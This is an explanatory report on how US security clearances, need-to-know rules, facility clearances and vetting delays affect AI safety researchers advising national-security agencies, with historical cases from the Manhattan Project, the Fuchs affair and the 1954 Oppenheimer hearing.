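# Security clearances and trusted standing for AI experts in national-security establishments

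## What a security clearance is and what trusted standing adds to it

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Information becomes classified when an official decides that its release would damage national security, and its holders may then share it only with people the state has vetted. The American system has roots in the Second World War and took shape in the early 1950s. About 4.2 million people held a US clearance in October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023).

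Soldiers, intelligence analysts and engineers at arms manufacturers need clearances to do their jobs, but AI safety researchers mostly did not until governments began to worry that the most capable ("frontier") AI models could help someone break into a power grid or build a weapon. How much a model would help depends partly on facts that states keep secret, such as which methods work and what an adversary already has. Yet the people who know the models best are mostly outside government. The legal research group LawAI interviewed practitioners in government, industry, universities and nonprofits, and found that the US government's AI security teams are typically small and overextended.

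Trusted standing is a clearance together with the relationships, record and invitations that lead officials to share information with an outsider and act on their advice. Vetting alone is not enough, because officials share information with people they know and act on advice from people whose judgement they have some reason to respect. A clearance comes from a procedure with forms and published criteria, but nobody has written a procedure for gaining the rest.

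### Levels and compartments

The US government sorts classified information into three levels by the harm that disclosure could cause: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A clearance at one level covers the levels beneath it. The agency that owns a piece of information sets its level, so two agencies may mark similar material differently.

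Some material carries further restrictions. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence held in separate compartments, usually because disclosure would expose a source or a collection method. Each compartment requires its own approval in addition to a clearance. Special access programmes work similarly for highly sensitive projects and policies, such as an unannounced weapon. Access to either requires stricter vetting than access to other information at the same classification level. Someone with a Top Secret clearance may therefore know nothing about a compartment in the same building, not even its name.

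The Department of Energy, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has two clearances of its own, called the L and Q access authorisations. The department guards Restricted Data, a legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material inside them. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* matches the L to a Confidential or Secret clearance and the Q to a Top Secret one. However, Secret Restricted Data requires a Q, because the department treats nuclear secrets as more sensitive than other secrets with the same marking. Otherwise the department accepts other agencies' clearances and expects them to accept a Q, a practice known as reciprocity. Other countries, including Britain, have their own clearance levels.

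### From sponsor to briefing

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. An agency or cleared contractor must sponsor them by requesting one. An agency first decides that a particular position requires classified access, and it pays for an investigation only once it has a candidate for that position. The cost is modest. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two investigations that agencies normally order for clearances were priced in 2023 at $420 for the lighter one and $5,410 for the fuller one. Outside experts usually lack an insider who wants to bring them in. Candidates must also be US citizens, with rare exceptions.

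Next comes a long questionnaire about the applicant's foreign contacts, finances, drug use, police record and much else. For decades this was Standard Form 86. Agencies collected the first copies of its replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, in early 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of reforming the system. Candour matters a great deal at this stage. In *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a guide written for the government, RAND researchers Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) warn that hiding past drug use can raise more serious concerns than the drug use itself.

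The applicant then goes through an initial screening, which may produce an interim clearance, followed by a background investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out about 95 per cent of the executive branch's background investigations. Its investigators check records, interview the applicant if the clearance level requires it, and report both the worrying facts and any that mitigate them, but they do not decide whether to grant the clearance. In early 2026, the investigation alone took an average of 57 days for Top Secret cases, excluding the slowest tenth.

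Some intelligence and law-enforcement agencies require a polygraph for particular posts and may add a medical or psychological examination, but most agencies do not use a polygraph. The owners of SCI and special access programmes can also impose conditions on people who already hold the right clearance. The Department of Energy lists passing a polygraph and having no foreign-born relatives as two common conditions. The condition on relatives would exclude many AI researchers who would be accepted under the ordinary guidelines.

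During adjudication, officials weigh the investigation's findings and grant or refuse the clearance. For simpler cases, agencies increasingly use software that applies fixed rules instead of a manual review. A successful applicant signs a nondisclosure agreement, attends a security briefing and enters continuous vetting, in which automated record checks run for as long as the person stays in the job. Continuous vetting has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations, which took place every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. Entry to a compartment or special programme also requires a read-in, a briefing that gives a person access to particular classified information, sometimes for one occasion only.

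### The thirteen guidelines and the whole person

Adjudicators across the US government apply one set of criteria, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called Security Executive Agent Directive 4 or SEAD 4. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy under that title. The guidelines cover thirteen subjects:

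- A: allegiance to the United States
- B: foreign influence
- C: foreign preference
- D: sexual behaviour
- E: personal conduct
- F: financial considerations
- G: alcohol consumption
- H: drug involvement and substance misuse
- I: psychological conditions
- J: criminal conduct
- K: handling protected information
- L: outside activities
- M: use of information technology

Each heading lists a concern, the conditions that could disqualify someone, and the conditions that could mitigate the concern. Under foreign influence, for example, the concern is that ties abroad might divide a person's allegiance or give a foreign government a way to pressure them. A research partner who lives overseas counts as a relevant contact, but the tie could disqualify the applicant only if it creates a heightened risk of exploitation or coercion. The adjudicator can weigh that risk against the nature of the relationship,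 the country concerned and the depth of the applicant's roots in the United States. The country matters because some governments are known to target Americans for secrets, though Walsh and colleagues write that no blacklist of countries exists.

Adjudicators make what the directive calls a "whole-person" judgement, based on all reliable information about someone, past and present, good and bad, rather than adding up a score. For any troubling conduct, they consider how serious it was, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age at the time, whether they took part voluntarily, what has changed since, the motive, whether it exposes them to blackmail or other pressure, and how likely it is to recur. Two applicants with the same debt can therefore get different decisions if, for example, one fell behind after a medical emergency and has been repaying, while the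 other gambled and ignored the creditors.

A clearance must be "clearly consistent" with US interests, and the Security Executive Agent instructs adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant. A problem under a single guideline can be enough for a refusal, even if it is old and not part of a pattern. Instead of refusing, an adjudicator may recommend approval with a warning, or with an exception where particular measures can contain the risk. Applicants who are refused can appeal within the agency, but courts generally will not review the decision.

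None of the thirteen guidelines used to decide security clearances covers skill in a field. Guideline M concerns the misuse of computer systems, and programming ability doesn't count in an applicant's favor under it. An adjudicator who approves a machine-learning researcher has concluded that she is likely to keep secrets and resist pressure, but has not assessed whether she is right about machine learning.

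### Need to know, a cleared employer and an approved room

A favourable adjudication does not by itself give anyone access to classified information. eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions*, a section of the federal regulations for contractors, defines an "authorized person" as someone who has been found eligible, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need to know. The need-to-know rule restricts cleared people to the classified information their work requires, which limits what any one disloyal or careless person can give away. It applies regardless of rank. Members of Congress need no clearance, because the Constitution sets the qualifications for their office, but agencies can still withhold material that falls outside their legislative work.

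The person who holds the information decides whether someone else needs it. This makes access difficult for an outside expert, because she cannot ask for a document she has never heard of, and an official who does not understand her work may not see why the document would matter to her.

People outside government face a second requirement, because their employer needs approval too. A facility clearance is a government's decision that an organisation may do classified work, and under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* neither a company nor its staff may see anything classified until the company has one. An organisation cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and it must need classified access for a legitimate government purpose. It must also exist under US law, be located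 on US territory and not be under foreign ownership or influence to a degree that would worry the reviewing agency. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats must all qualify for clearances themselves. A small nonprofit might therefore need to have its director vetted before an employee could read a single classified report.

Many applicants have their paperwork rejected at the first attempt. DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023) reports a rejection rate of 53 per cent for sponsorship packages and 70 per cent for packages seeking a new or upgraded facility clearance. Applicants could presumably correct and resubmit most of these, since the average package in the second group went through two and a half rounds. The regulations also let an agency request a limited facility clearance for one tightly defined contract,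 if it shows a compelling need and formally accepts the risk. For self-employed consultants, they let the responsible security agency decide whether a facility clearance is necessary at all.

A facility clearance does not include permission to store classified material, which requires separate approval of the safes, vaults or "closed areas" where it will be kept. The rules for sensitive compartmented information (SCI) are stricter. People may read, discuss or store it only inside a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a space the government has accredited as secure against intruders and eavesdropping. Visitors normally leave their phones outside. A historian can work in such a room with a chair and a folder, but someone testing an AI model against classified facts has to run the model on computers approved to hold those facts, not on a laptop connected to a commercial cloud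 service.

### What the holder owes afterwards

The nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, binds its signer for life, even after they leave the job, lose the clearance or fall out with the agency. Only the government can release them from the duty or declassify the information. People who disclose classified information without authorisation can lose their clearance and career, and in serious cases they are prosecuted. While the clearance is active, holders must also report matters such as foreign travel and certain new foreign contacts.

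People with access to SCI sign a second agreement that places a heavier burden on anyone who publishes. They promise to submit for review, before showing it to any uncleared person, any writing, including fiction, that contains SCI, purports to contain it or describes activities that relate to it. The agency that last gave them access has 30 working days to respond and can require cuts. In 1980 the US Supreme Court enforced a similar promise against Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency officer who had published a memoir of the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, but the Court still ordered Snepp to hand over his profits.

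These limits on publishing are a real drawback for an AI safety researcher. Her standing among colleagues comes from papers, public criticism and talks, often produced within weeks of a model's release, and interest in a finding may fade during a month's delay. If she publishes a guess about how a model could assist an attack, and the guess resembles something she read in a SCIF, she may also have to show that she reached it independently. Some researchers will reasonably decide to go without a clearance to keep their freedom to speak.

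### Eligibility, access and trust

The everyday phrase "has a clearance" can conflate eligibility, access and trust. Eligibility is the adjudicator's finding about a person's character and ties. Regulations define access as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, which depends on a current job, a sponsor, a need to know and a place to read. For an adviser, trust means that officials think to consult the person and believe the answer. Even official statistics combine eligibility and access, since the 4.2 million clearance holders of 2019 include people whom the government classes as "eligible, but not in access".

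Joan Petrie, an invented researcher, is a US citizen who spent four years at a defence contractor, where she received a Top Secret clearance for work on network security. Last year she joined a nonprofit that measures how much AI models help with cyberattacks. Her eligibility lasts for a set period after the move, and an agency security officer could find her name in a government database. She is an acceptable risk under SEAD 4.

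Petrie cannot read classified material because her clearance is inactive. No agency sponsors her present work, and her nonprofit has neither a facility clearance nor a contract that would justify one. Suppose an intelligence agency has evidence that a foreign group used a commercial model to break into a water utility, in a way that resembles a weakness described in her latest paper. Explaining the break-in would require both the analysts' evidence and her knowledge of the weakness. But nobody has established that she needs to know, because nobody on the case has read the paper.

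An agency could restore her formal access by hiring her as a consultant, reactivating her clearance and reading her in, but the analysts still wouldn't know her. They would have no record of her earlier calls and might be unable to judge her argument on its merits. LawAI found that even the government's hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate specialised AI talent. If she told the analysts that their assessment was wrong, they would have to choose between her judgment and that of a colleague of ten years, and they might reject hers even if she was right. A few earlier warnings that had proved correct, or one respected official willing to vouch for her, would then help her more than a higher clearance.

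Trusted standing can also help a person get access, because officials who already want a particular person's help can shorten the formal process. The Congressional Research Service lists several provisions for this. Agencies can grant temporary access before an investigation ends, and an agency head can authorise emergency access for someone otherwise ineligible when a threat is imminent. In compelling circumstances, an agency may give limited access to a foreigner with special expertise, provided that investigators can examine the previous ten years of that person's life. Each of these exceptions begins with an official who has someone in mind, and no official has thought to look for Petrie, whose name is in the database.

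## How long an American clearance takes

In the spring of 2026, defence contractors' staff waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. Those figures cover only the vetting, not the search for a sponsor or the separate approvals for intelligence compartments. The wait has risen and fallen over the past decade with the number of people in the queue. AI experts join the same queue as soldiers and border officers unless an official arranges an exception.

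### Two backlogs in ten years

In April 2018 the US government had 725,000 background investigations pending, the peak of the first backlog, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. At their slowest in the late 2010s, Top Secret investigations took 411 days, not including adjudication. In March 2018 the Performance Accountability Council had launched a reform programme, Trusted Workforce 2.0, whose first phase was aimed at the backlog. The phase succeeded, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025), and by 2020 the system had largely recovered.

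The improvement did not last. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that runs most investigations, had more than 290,000 cases pending in September 2024. In the quarters charted in ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to process a security clearance* (2025), contractors waited 239 to 249 days for a Top Secret clearance and 140 to 168 days for a Secret one. Between April and June 2025, the investigation alone averaged 163 days for Top Secret cases across DCSA's caseload, about twice the target at the time.

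DCSA then cut its queue by 65 per cent in about a year, to roughly 100,000 cases in January 2026. Across the government, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, the full process for a Top Secret post took 220 days in the summer of 2025 and 148 days in the first three months of 2026. DCSA stopped counting reinvestigations in its queue in 2022, but this explains only a small part of the queue's longer fall from 725,000, because reinvestigations have made up only about a tenth of cases since then.

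By June 2026 the queue was growing again. The Performance Accountability Council reported 121,000 cases in its main report for that quarter and more than 152,000 in the accompanying *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The armed forces and other agencies had submitted a surge of requests, and automated checks on existing clearance holders had raised thousands of alerts that investigators had to follow up. Investigations were still getting faster, but the Council warned that the longer queue could slow them.

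The delays also affect the agencies that most need technical staff. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA was trying to rebuild after losing staff the year before.

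### What Trusted Workforce 2.0 changes

The reforms now affect almost every stage of vetting. They replace five levels of investigation with three. Secret clearances and the Energy Department's L clearance fall under the "moderate" level, while Top Secret clearances, SCI access and the Q clearance fall under the "high" level. The reforms also end routine reinvestigations and are meant to bring agencies' vetting records into one repository, so that a new employer can see what an earlier one checked.

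The Council's target for the whole process is 75 days in the high tier and 40 in the moderate tier. For the spring of 2026 it projected 146 and 82 days, roughly double the targets, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. It rated its own progress on speed as "fair". Much of the programme is not yet in place. In April 2026, eight years after its launch, the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the others have until the end of September 2027 to do the same.

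Seven years into the Trusted Workforce 2.0 programme, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, surveyed 45 departments and agencies and 626 contractors. Respondents reported some improvements but doubted that the programme was delivering substantial reform, according to Doubleday, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*.

Automation may save more time. By mid-2026, 39 of a planned 68 agencies were using automated adjudication for simple cases, though the rules that the Council described cover Secret clearances and some lower-risk public jobs, not Top Secret. DCSA is also trying AI on investigations. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that an official described using it for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. But the investigation is no longer the longest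 stage for contractors. Even if AI finished every investigation instantly, a contractor's Top Secret case would still take 146 days, compared with 243 now.

### Where the 243 days go

The latest figures for contractors cover April to June 2026, the third quarter of fiscal year 2026. According to ClearanceJobs, DCSA officials reported that a first Top Secret clearance took 20 days to initiate, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. For a Secret clearance, the same stages took 21, 59 and 117 days.

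Adjudication became the slowest stage partly because investigations had sped up. A DCSA adviser explained at the March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security, that as DCSA worked through its backlog of investigations, the finished cases went to adjudicators and added to their workload. Between the end of September 2025 and late February 2026, the number of contractors' Top Secret cases under investigation fell from 12,300 to 4,900, while the number awaiting adjudication rose from 1,600 to 3,000. Secret cases awaiting adjudication more than doubled, to about 9,000. DCSA was trying to close the straightforward cases quickly and expected adjudication times to improve by the next quarter.

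The director of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told the same meeting that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Much of the 126 days is therefore presumably spent waiting in a queue rather than on difficult decisions.

### Why the official figures disagree

Officials published several averages for the same three months of 2026. They range from 67 to 243 days for Top Secret.

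| What the average covers | Whose cases | Which cases | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only | DCSA's, across government | Fastest 90% | 67 days | 49 days |
| Investigation only | DCSA's, across government | All | 82 days | 57 days |
| Investigation only | Defence contractors' | All | 97 days | 59 days |
| Whole process | Whole government's | Fastest 90% | 146 days (projected) | 82 days (projected) |
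| Whole process | Defence contractors' | All | 243 days | 197 days |

The government-wide investigation figures use the new tiers, which include some sensitive posts that need no clearance.

The largest gap comes from counting only the investigation, which leaves out the initial paperwork and final adjudication. For that reason alone, it would be wrong to say that clearances take 67 days. Contractors' investigations also took longer than the government-wide average.

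In 2004 Congress established a measure that counts only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, and the Council did not begin to average all cases until the spring of 2026. Including the slowest tenth raised the average Top Secret investigation from 67 days to 82. The excluded cases must therefore have averaged roughly 217 days, since (82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217. AI researchers with co-authors and relatives in several countries may well be among them, since foreign ties give investigators more to check.

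The change of method also makes it hard to tell whether contractors are waiting longer. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) put the fastest 90 per cent of contractors' Top Secret cases at 227 days in the last three months of 2025. The figure for the following spring, 243 days, covers all cases, so including the slowest 10 per cent could account for the whole rise.

Some figures changed after they were published. The Council first reported that Top Secret investigations had fallen to 57 days by the end of March 2026, the fastest pace in more than a decade. Its next report gave 90 days for that quarter, again excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The lower number may describe only the last weeks of the quarter, but the Council did not explain the difference. In *DCSA Processing Times*, Jones found another unannounced revision, in which the government-wide time for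 a Secret clearance in late 2025 went from 104 days to 92.

Older figures have a more serious problem. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) recalculated 42 timeliness statistics from the third quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 36 of them, or 86 per cent, inaccurate. An error at DCSA accounted for 30 of the 36. The agency was supposed to remove the tenth of cases that took longest overall and then average each stage over the remaining cases. Instead, it removed the slowest tenth separately for each stage. A case with a quick investigation and a very slow adjudication could therefore be left out of the adjudication average but still lower the investigation average.

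The error made every stage look faster than it was. GAO found that it affected 95 per cent of clearances across the government, and that the figures given to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 had underestimated the wait. Officials once concluded that the Pentagon had met a target for contractors when it had not. DCSA corrected the method for data from October 2024 onwards. The recovery of 2020 was therefore somewhat weaker than reported, and part of the later relapse may reflect the corrected method. The queue, however, grew and shrank independently of the error.

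GAO also found that the official count of processing time started only when an applicant submitted the form. It left out the 3 to 10 days that people typically need to complete the form, and another 2 to 5 if they have to correct it. The intelligence director's office, which oversees the system, planned to start counting this time in fiscal 2026. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 GAO was still pressing that office to act on GAO's vetting recommendations.

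Clearance times are hardest to assess at the intelligence agencies. Several of them run their own investigations, so DCSA's averages are a poor guide to how long they take. The government-wide average includes their data, but the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the FBI submit only summary totals, not individual cases that the intelligence director's office could check. In 2023 the intelligence community's inspector general reviewed seven intelligence organisations and found that several recorded their times inaccurately and that they did not all calculate them in the same way.

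The U.S. Intelligence Community's guide for job applicants, *Intelligence Community security clearance process*, puts the average wait at 9 to 12 months, longer than any of the averages above. This estimate includes steps such as polygraphs and medical examinations where an agency requires them.

### Ways to start sooner

Most people can start work before their investigation ends, through a preliminary determination based on a clean form, fingerprints and the most informative record checks. In the spring of 2026 this determination took an average of 24 days for high-tier posts and 11 for moderate ones, so it can bring a start date forward by months. The Council estimates that about 80 per cent of people in vetting can begin work this way, but it had to collect the data from agencies one by one, and only about half of them replied in the previous quarter.

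A newcomer who starts work before the full investigation is finished needs an interim clearance to read classified information. This grants provisional access based on early checks. The White House used interim clearances for incoming staff in 2025. An agency can withdraw one if investigators find a problem, and the owner of a compartment or special programme may refuse to accept it. An AI evaluator with an interim clearance might therefore read a Secret summary of a cyberattack within weeks but wait much longer for the intelligence behind it.

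Reciprocity, which the reformers call a "transfer of trust", can eliminate almost all of the wait for people who already hold a clearance from another agency, but it doesn't help researchers who have never held one. Reciprocity within the Pentagon took about two days in the spring of 2026. GAO found in January 2024 that the intelligence director's office had no reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's clearances, so nobody knows how well the practice works across the government. The intelligence agencies warn applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the process. Officials are building a system to let those agencies share vetting records more easily.

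Continuous vetting saves time mainly for people who already hold clearances, because they no longer go through periodic reinvestigations. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the first quarter of 2025 but only 73 in the spring of 2026, which should free investigators for new applicants. But continuous vetting also produces alerts that need follow-up, and the follow-up investigations in DCSA's queue tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. Contractors have complained that an unresolved alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new contract or special programme, and that DCSA gives no reliable date for resolving it.

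### Sponsored in January, cleared in September

Suppose an agency sponsors an AI researcher for a first Top Secret clearance on 4 January 2027. If the official clock starts that day and every stage takes the average time for contractors, her case goes to investigators on 24 January. They finish on 1 May, and an adjudicator approves her clearance on 4 September, 243 days after the clock started.

AI models will probably have changed a good deal by then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 it estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would grow roughly 4.7-fold in the eight months between her sponsorship and her clearance. The longest horizon METR had measured among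 public models in November was 27 hours. A model with that horizon in January would have a successor in September with a horizon of about 126 hours, or roughly three working weeks.

The trend might slow or speed up, and a longer time horizon does not translate directly into a more dangerous model. Even so, an agency may sponsor her in January over a question about a model that few people still use in September. Her wait is also about eight times as long as the 30 days of pre-release access to a new frontier model that the government can get under its review framework.

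If she received an interim clearance in 24 days, the average for a high-tier preliminary determination, she could start reading some classified material on 28 January, when time horizons would have grown by only about 16 per cent. If she instead accepted a conditional job offer from an intelligence agency on 4 January and waited the usual 9 to 12 months, she would start between October 2027 and January 2028, when time horizons would be roughly six to ten times as long.

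The September date is optimistic for an outsider, because 243 days covers only part of the process. She first has to find a sponsor, and no official figure includes the time that takes. Her employer may also need a facility clearance. DCSA aims to finish 90 per cent of facility vetting within 14 days of receiving a package and the rest within 30, though a rejected package would add time.

SCI access requires a further step, and some agencies add a polygraph. Contractors told NISPPAC that the armed services had made no progress for more than a year on fixing their inefficient process for nominating people for compartments. The delay seems at least partly avoidable, since an Air Force trial cut processing times by 60 to 80 per cent. The Pentagon's representative said the trial recovered about $100 million a year in working time that contractors could not otherwise bill, and promised to press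 the other services to adopt it.

She also needs a secure facility to work in. Contractors reported that accrediting one takes 12 to 18 months, mainly because a single accrediting organisation has a large backlog. If her employer applied for its own secure room on the day it obtained her sponsorship, the room would open between January and July 2028, long after she was cleared. Congress has authorised a pilot that lets small contractors and universities use another company's classified systems instead of building their own facilities, which could spare a small AI research group that wait.

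## Physicists with clearances at Los Alamos and in JASON

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed physicists faster than investigators could vet them, so the US government let scientists start secret work before their checks were finished. Many of the best candidates were recent refugees from Europe or had belonged to left-wing groups in the 1930s. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge of the project in 1942 and settled the hardest security cases himself.

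### Recruits first, checks later

Project leaders weighed the risk a recruit posed against what he could contribute to the bomb, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Most newcomers went through a routine check. If it turned up something worrying, or too little about the person's past, army agents made a second, more thorough check, though the project did not always wait for the results. Scientists who had just arrived from abroad often needed this second check.

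*The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) transcribes a letter that General Groves sent in November 1946 to David Lilienthal, head of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Groves wrote that he had knowingly cleared people despite considerable doubt about their character, associations and loyalty. Others had started work before their investigations were complete, and some had already seen project information when investigators found something against them. He now saw no reason to keep such people. Lilienthal answered that Groves had kept many of them on long after Hiroshima, so he could hardly have thought them very dangerous. Wellerstein reads the exchange as each man trying to shift the blame to the other. The scientists had gained access because the project needed them, and their access became precarious once the bombs existed.

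J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, was the most prominent of the risky appointments. He had worked on the bomb since late 1941 with only an interim clearance. Groves knew this when he chose Oppenheimer in February 1943 to direct the new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Oppenheimer had given money to Spanish war relief through Communist Party channels until the spring of 1942, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former party members.

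In June 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who was investigating Soviet espionage at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Pash raised the possibility of replacing him but recommended keeping him, with a warning about the Espionage Act and bodyguards who would also watch him. On 20 July Groves ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer "without delay, irrespective of the information which you have". In a memoir passage reproduced in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, Groves recalled that the security organisation had been unwilling to clear Oppenheimer. He had read the original evidence himself instead of relying on the security officers' conclusions.

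Groves later told the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for military security would have approved the appointment. That seems right. Groves could make the exception because he was responsible for finishing the bomb as well as keeping it secret, so turning away a good physicist would have hurt his own project. Today's adjudicators are not responsible for the projects that lose an expert when they deny a clearance.

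Groves was not as lenient with everyone. The army refused to let David Bohm, one of Oppenheimer's doctoral students, move to Los Alamos, although Oppenheimer had asked for him. When agents identified Radiation Laboratory employees who were passing information to Communist contacts, the laboratory dismissed them, and the army drafted some into posts where it could watch them.

A clearance also did not give access to the whole project. Groves wanted each person to know only what the job required, which is the need-to-know rule in its strictest form. A June 1943 agreement between Los Alamos and the project's Chicago laboratory named the people who could exchange information and the subjects they had to avoid. The rule was looser inside Los Alamos, where scientists with white badges could attend Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science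 & History.

Many physicists hated the restrictions on sharing information between teams. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because of them. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the restrictions had kept scientists from seeing that enough uranium-235 could be produced for bombs, and that without them "we could have had it eighteen months earlier". Groves thought they sped up the work by keeping people from pursuing problems that merely interested them, though neither man could test his claim.

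### Who checked Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, recruited him to Britain's atomic bomb project at Birmingham University. MI5, the British domestic security service, asked the city's chief constable whether Fuchs had come to notice for his politics. The chief constable said Fuchs had not, and passed on Peierls's assurance that he was trustworthy. An earlier report had identified Fuchs as a communist, but British officials discounted it as Nazi malice because it came from the German consulate.

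Fuchs began work in May 1941, before he had full clearance. Clearing him took several more months, according to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, an independent historian's study of the case. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) recounts how Britain eventually cleared him despite MI5's concerns. Many scientists with communist sympathies received wartime clearances that officials would have refused in peacetime.

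Fuchs went to the United States with a British team in 1943, and then on to Los Alamos. Groves accepted British officials' assurance that their security service had cleared every member of the team. The FBI had agreed that spring not to investigate people on the bomb project unless military intelligence asked it to, and the army never asked it to investigate Fuchs. By the summer of 1944 he was handing documents to Soviet intelligence. By one estimate, his information brought the first Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

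Officials later missed two more chances to catch him. After the war he worked at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment, where the security officer became suspicious of him in late 1946. MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947 but found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet handlers. In October 1947 British officials asked the US Atomic Energy Commission to clear him for a visit. The commission cleared him by letter 16 days later, without asking the FBI for even a name check. It explained in 1950 that it accepted British and Canadian clearances just as those countries accepted American ones.

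Wartime haste explains why Fuchs started in 1941 before anyone had cleared him, but not the failures of 1947, when the war was over and MI5 had months to watch him. The larger fault was in reciprocity, since the Americans relied on a British clearance that itself relied on a colleague's word. That colleague, Peierls, vouched for Fuchs honestly. He knew Fuchs's physics very well but had no means of knowing about his espionage, and any system in which experts vouch for one another has this weakness.

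Intercepted Soviet messages, not vetting, exposed Fuchs. He was sentenced to 14 years in prison on 1 March 1950, according to British government historians in *What's the Context?* (2020). On the day Fuchs's arrest became public, MI5 applied for warrants to intercept the communications of several other atomic scientists. His colleague Peierls had already been under investigation in 1949 as a possible source of the leak, and only learned years later how closely MI5 had looked at him. The British government introduced a more intrusive system, positive vetting, for people in atomic work, and Kassimeris and Price found that tighter security deprived some scientists of the access their jobs required.

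### The hearing of 1954

After the war Oppenheimer became the government's best-known scientific adviser, and in 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission reviewed his file and let him keep his clearance. In 1949 the committee of scientists he chaired advised the commission against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered work on the bomb anyway. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent.

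The following month the commission, now under Lewis Strauss, suspended his clearance. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he could give it up and resign as a consultant, or defend himself before a board, and he chose the board. The commission brought 24 charges, nearly all of them about his communist associations before and during the war. They covered his dealings with Pash in August 1943, when he reported that a friend had approached scientists on behalf of the Soviet Union but would not name the friend. He later identified him as Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French, and told the board that his original account had been "a cock-and-bull story". The last charge concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

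The hearing lasted about four weeks in April and May 1954. The commission cleared its own counsel, Roger Robb, but Oppenheimer's lawyer never received a clearance, so Robb could question witnesses using classified documents that the defence could not read.

Groves testified in 1954 that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the Atomic Energy Act, the 1946 law that made nuclear weapons information secret by default. He read the law as making clearance depend on whether a person might be a danger, regardless of past service or usefulness. This was a stricter standard than the one he had applied in 1943, when he ordered Oppenheimer cleared because he judged him worth the risk. Most of the evidence that Oppenheimer was a risk was already in the file when Groves signed that order.

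The board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. Gordon Gray, its chairman, and Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist, found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets. But they thought he had shown serious disregard for the security system, was open to influence and had been less than candid in his testimony. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, because his lack of enthusiasm had discouraged other scientists from working on it. Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented, objecting that the commission had known most of the damaging facts when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947.

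On 29 June 1954, a day before Oppenheimer's contract would have expired, the commissioners upheld the result by four to one. Strauss and the majority dropped the hydrogen bomb from their reasons and relied on what they considered defects of character and his continuing contact with communists such as Chevalier. The only scientist on each panel, and so the member best able to judge what the government was losing, voted for Oppenheimer. These were Evans on the board and Henry Smyth among the commissioners.

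Many scientists were appalled. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, told the board that it should never have accepted a charge based on a man's opinions. In July the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the bomb project had helped found, sent Strauss two statements on how to protect government employees' rights while improving security. Physicists shunned Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's chief advocate, for years because he had testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands.

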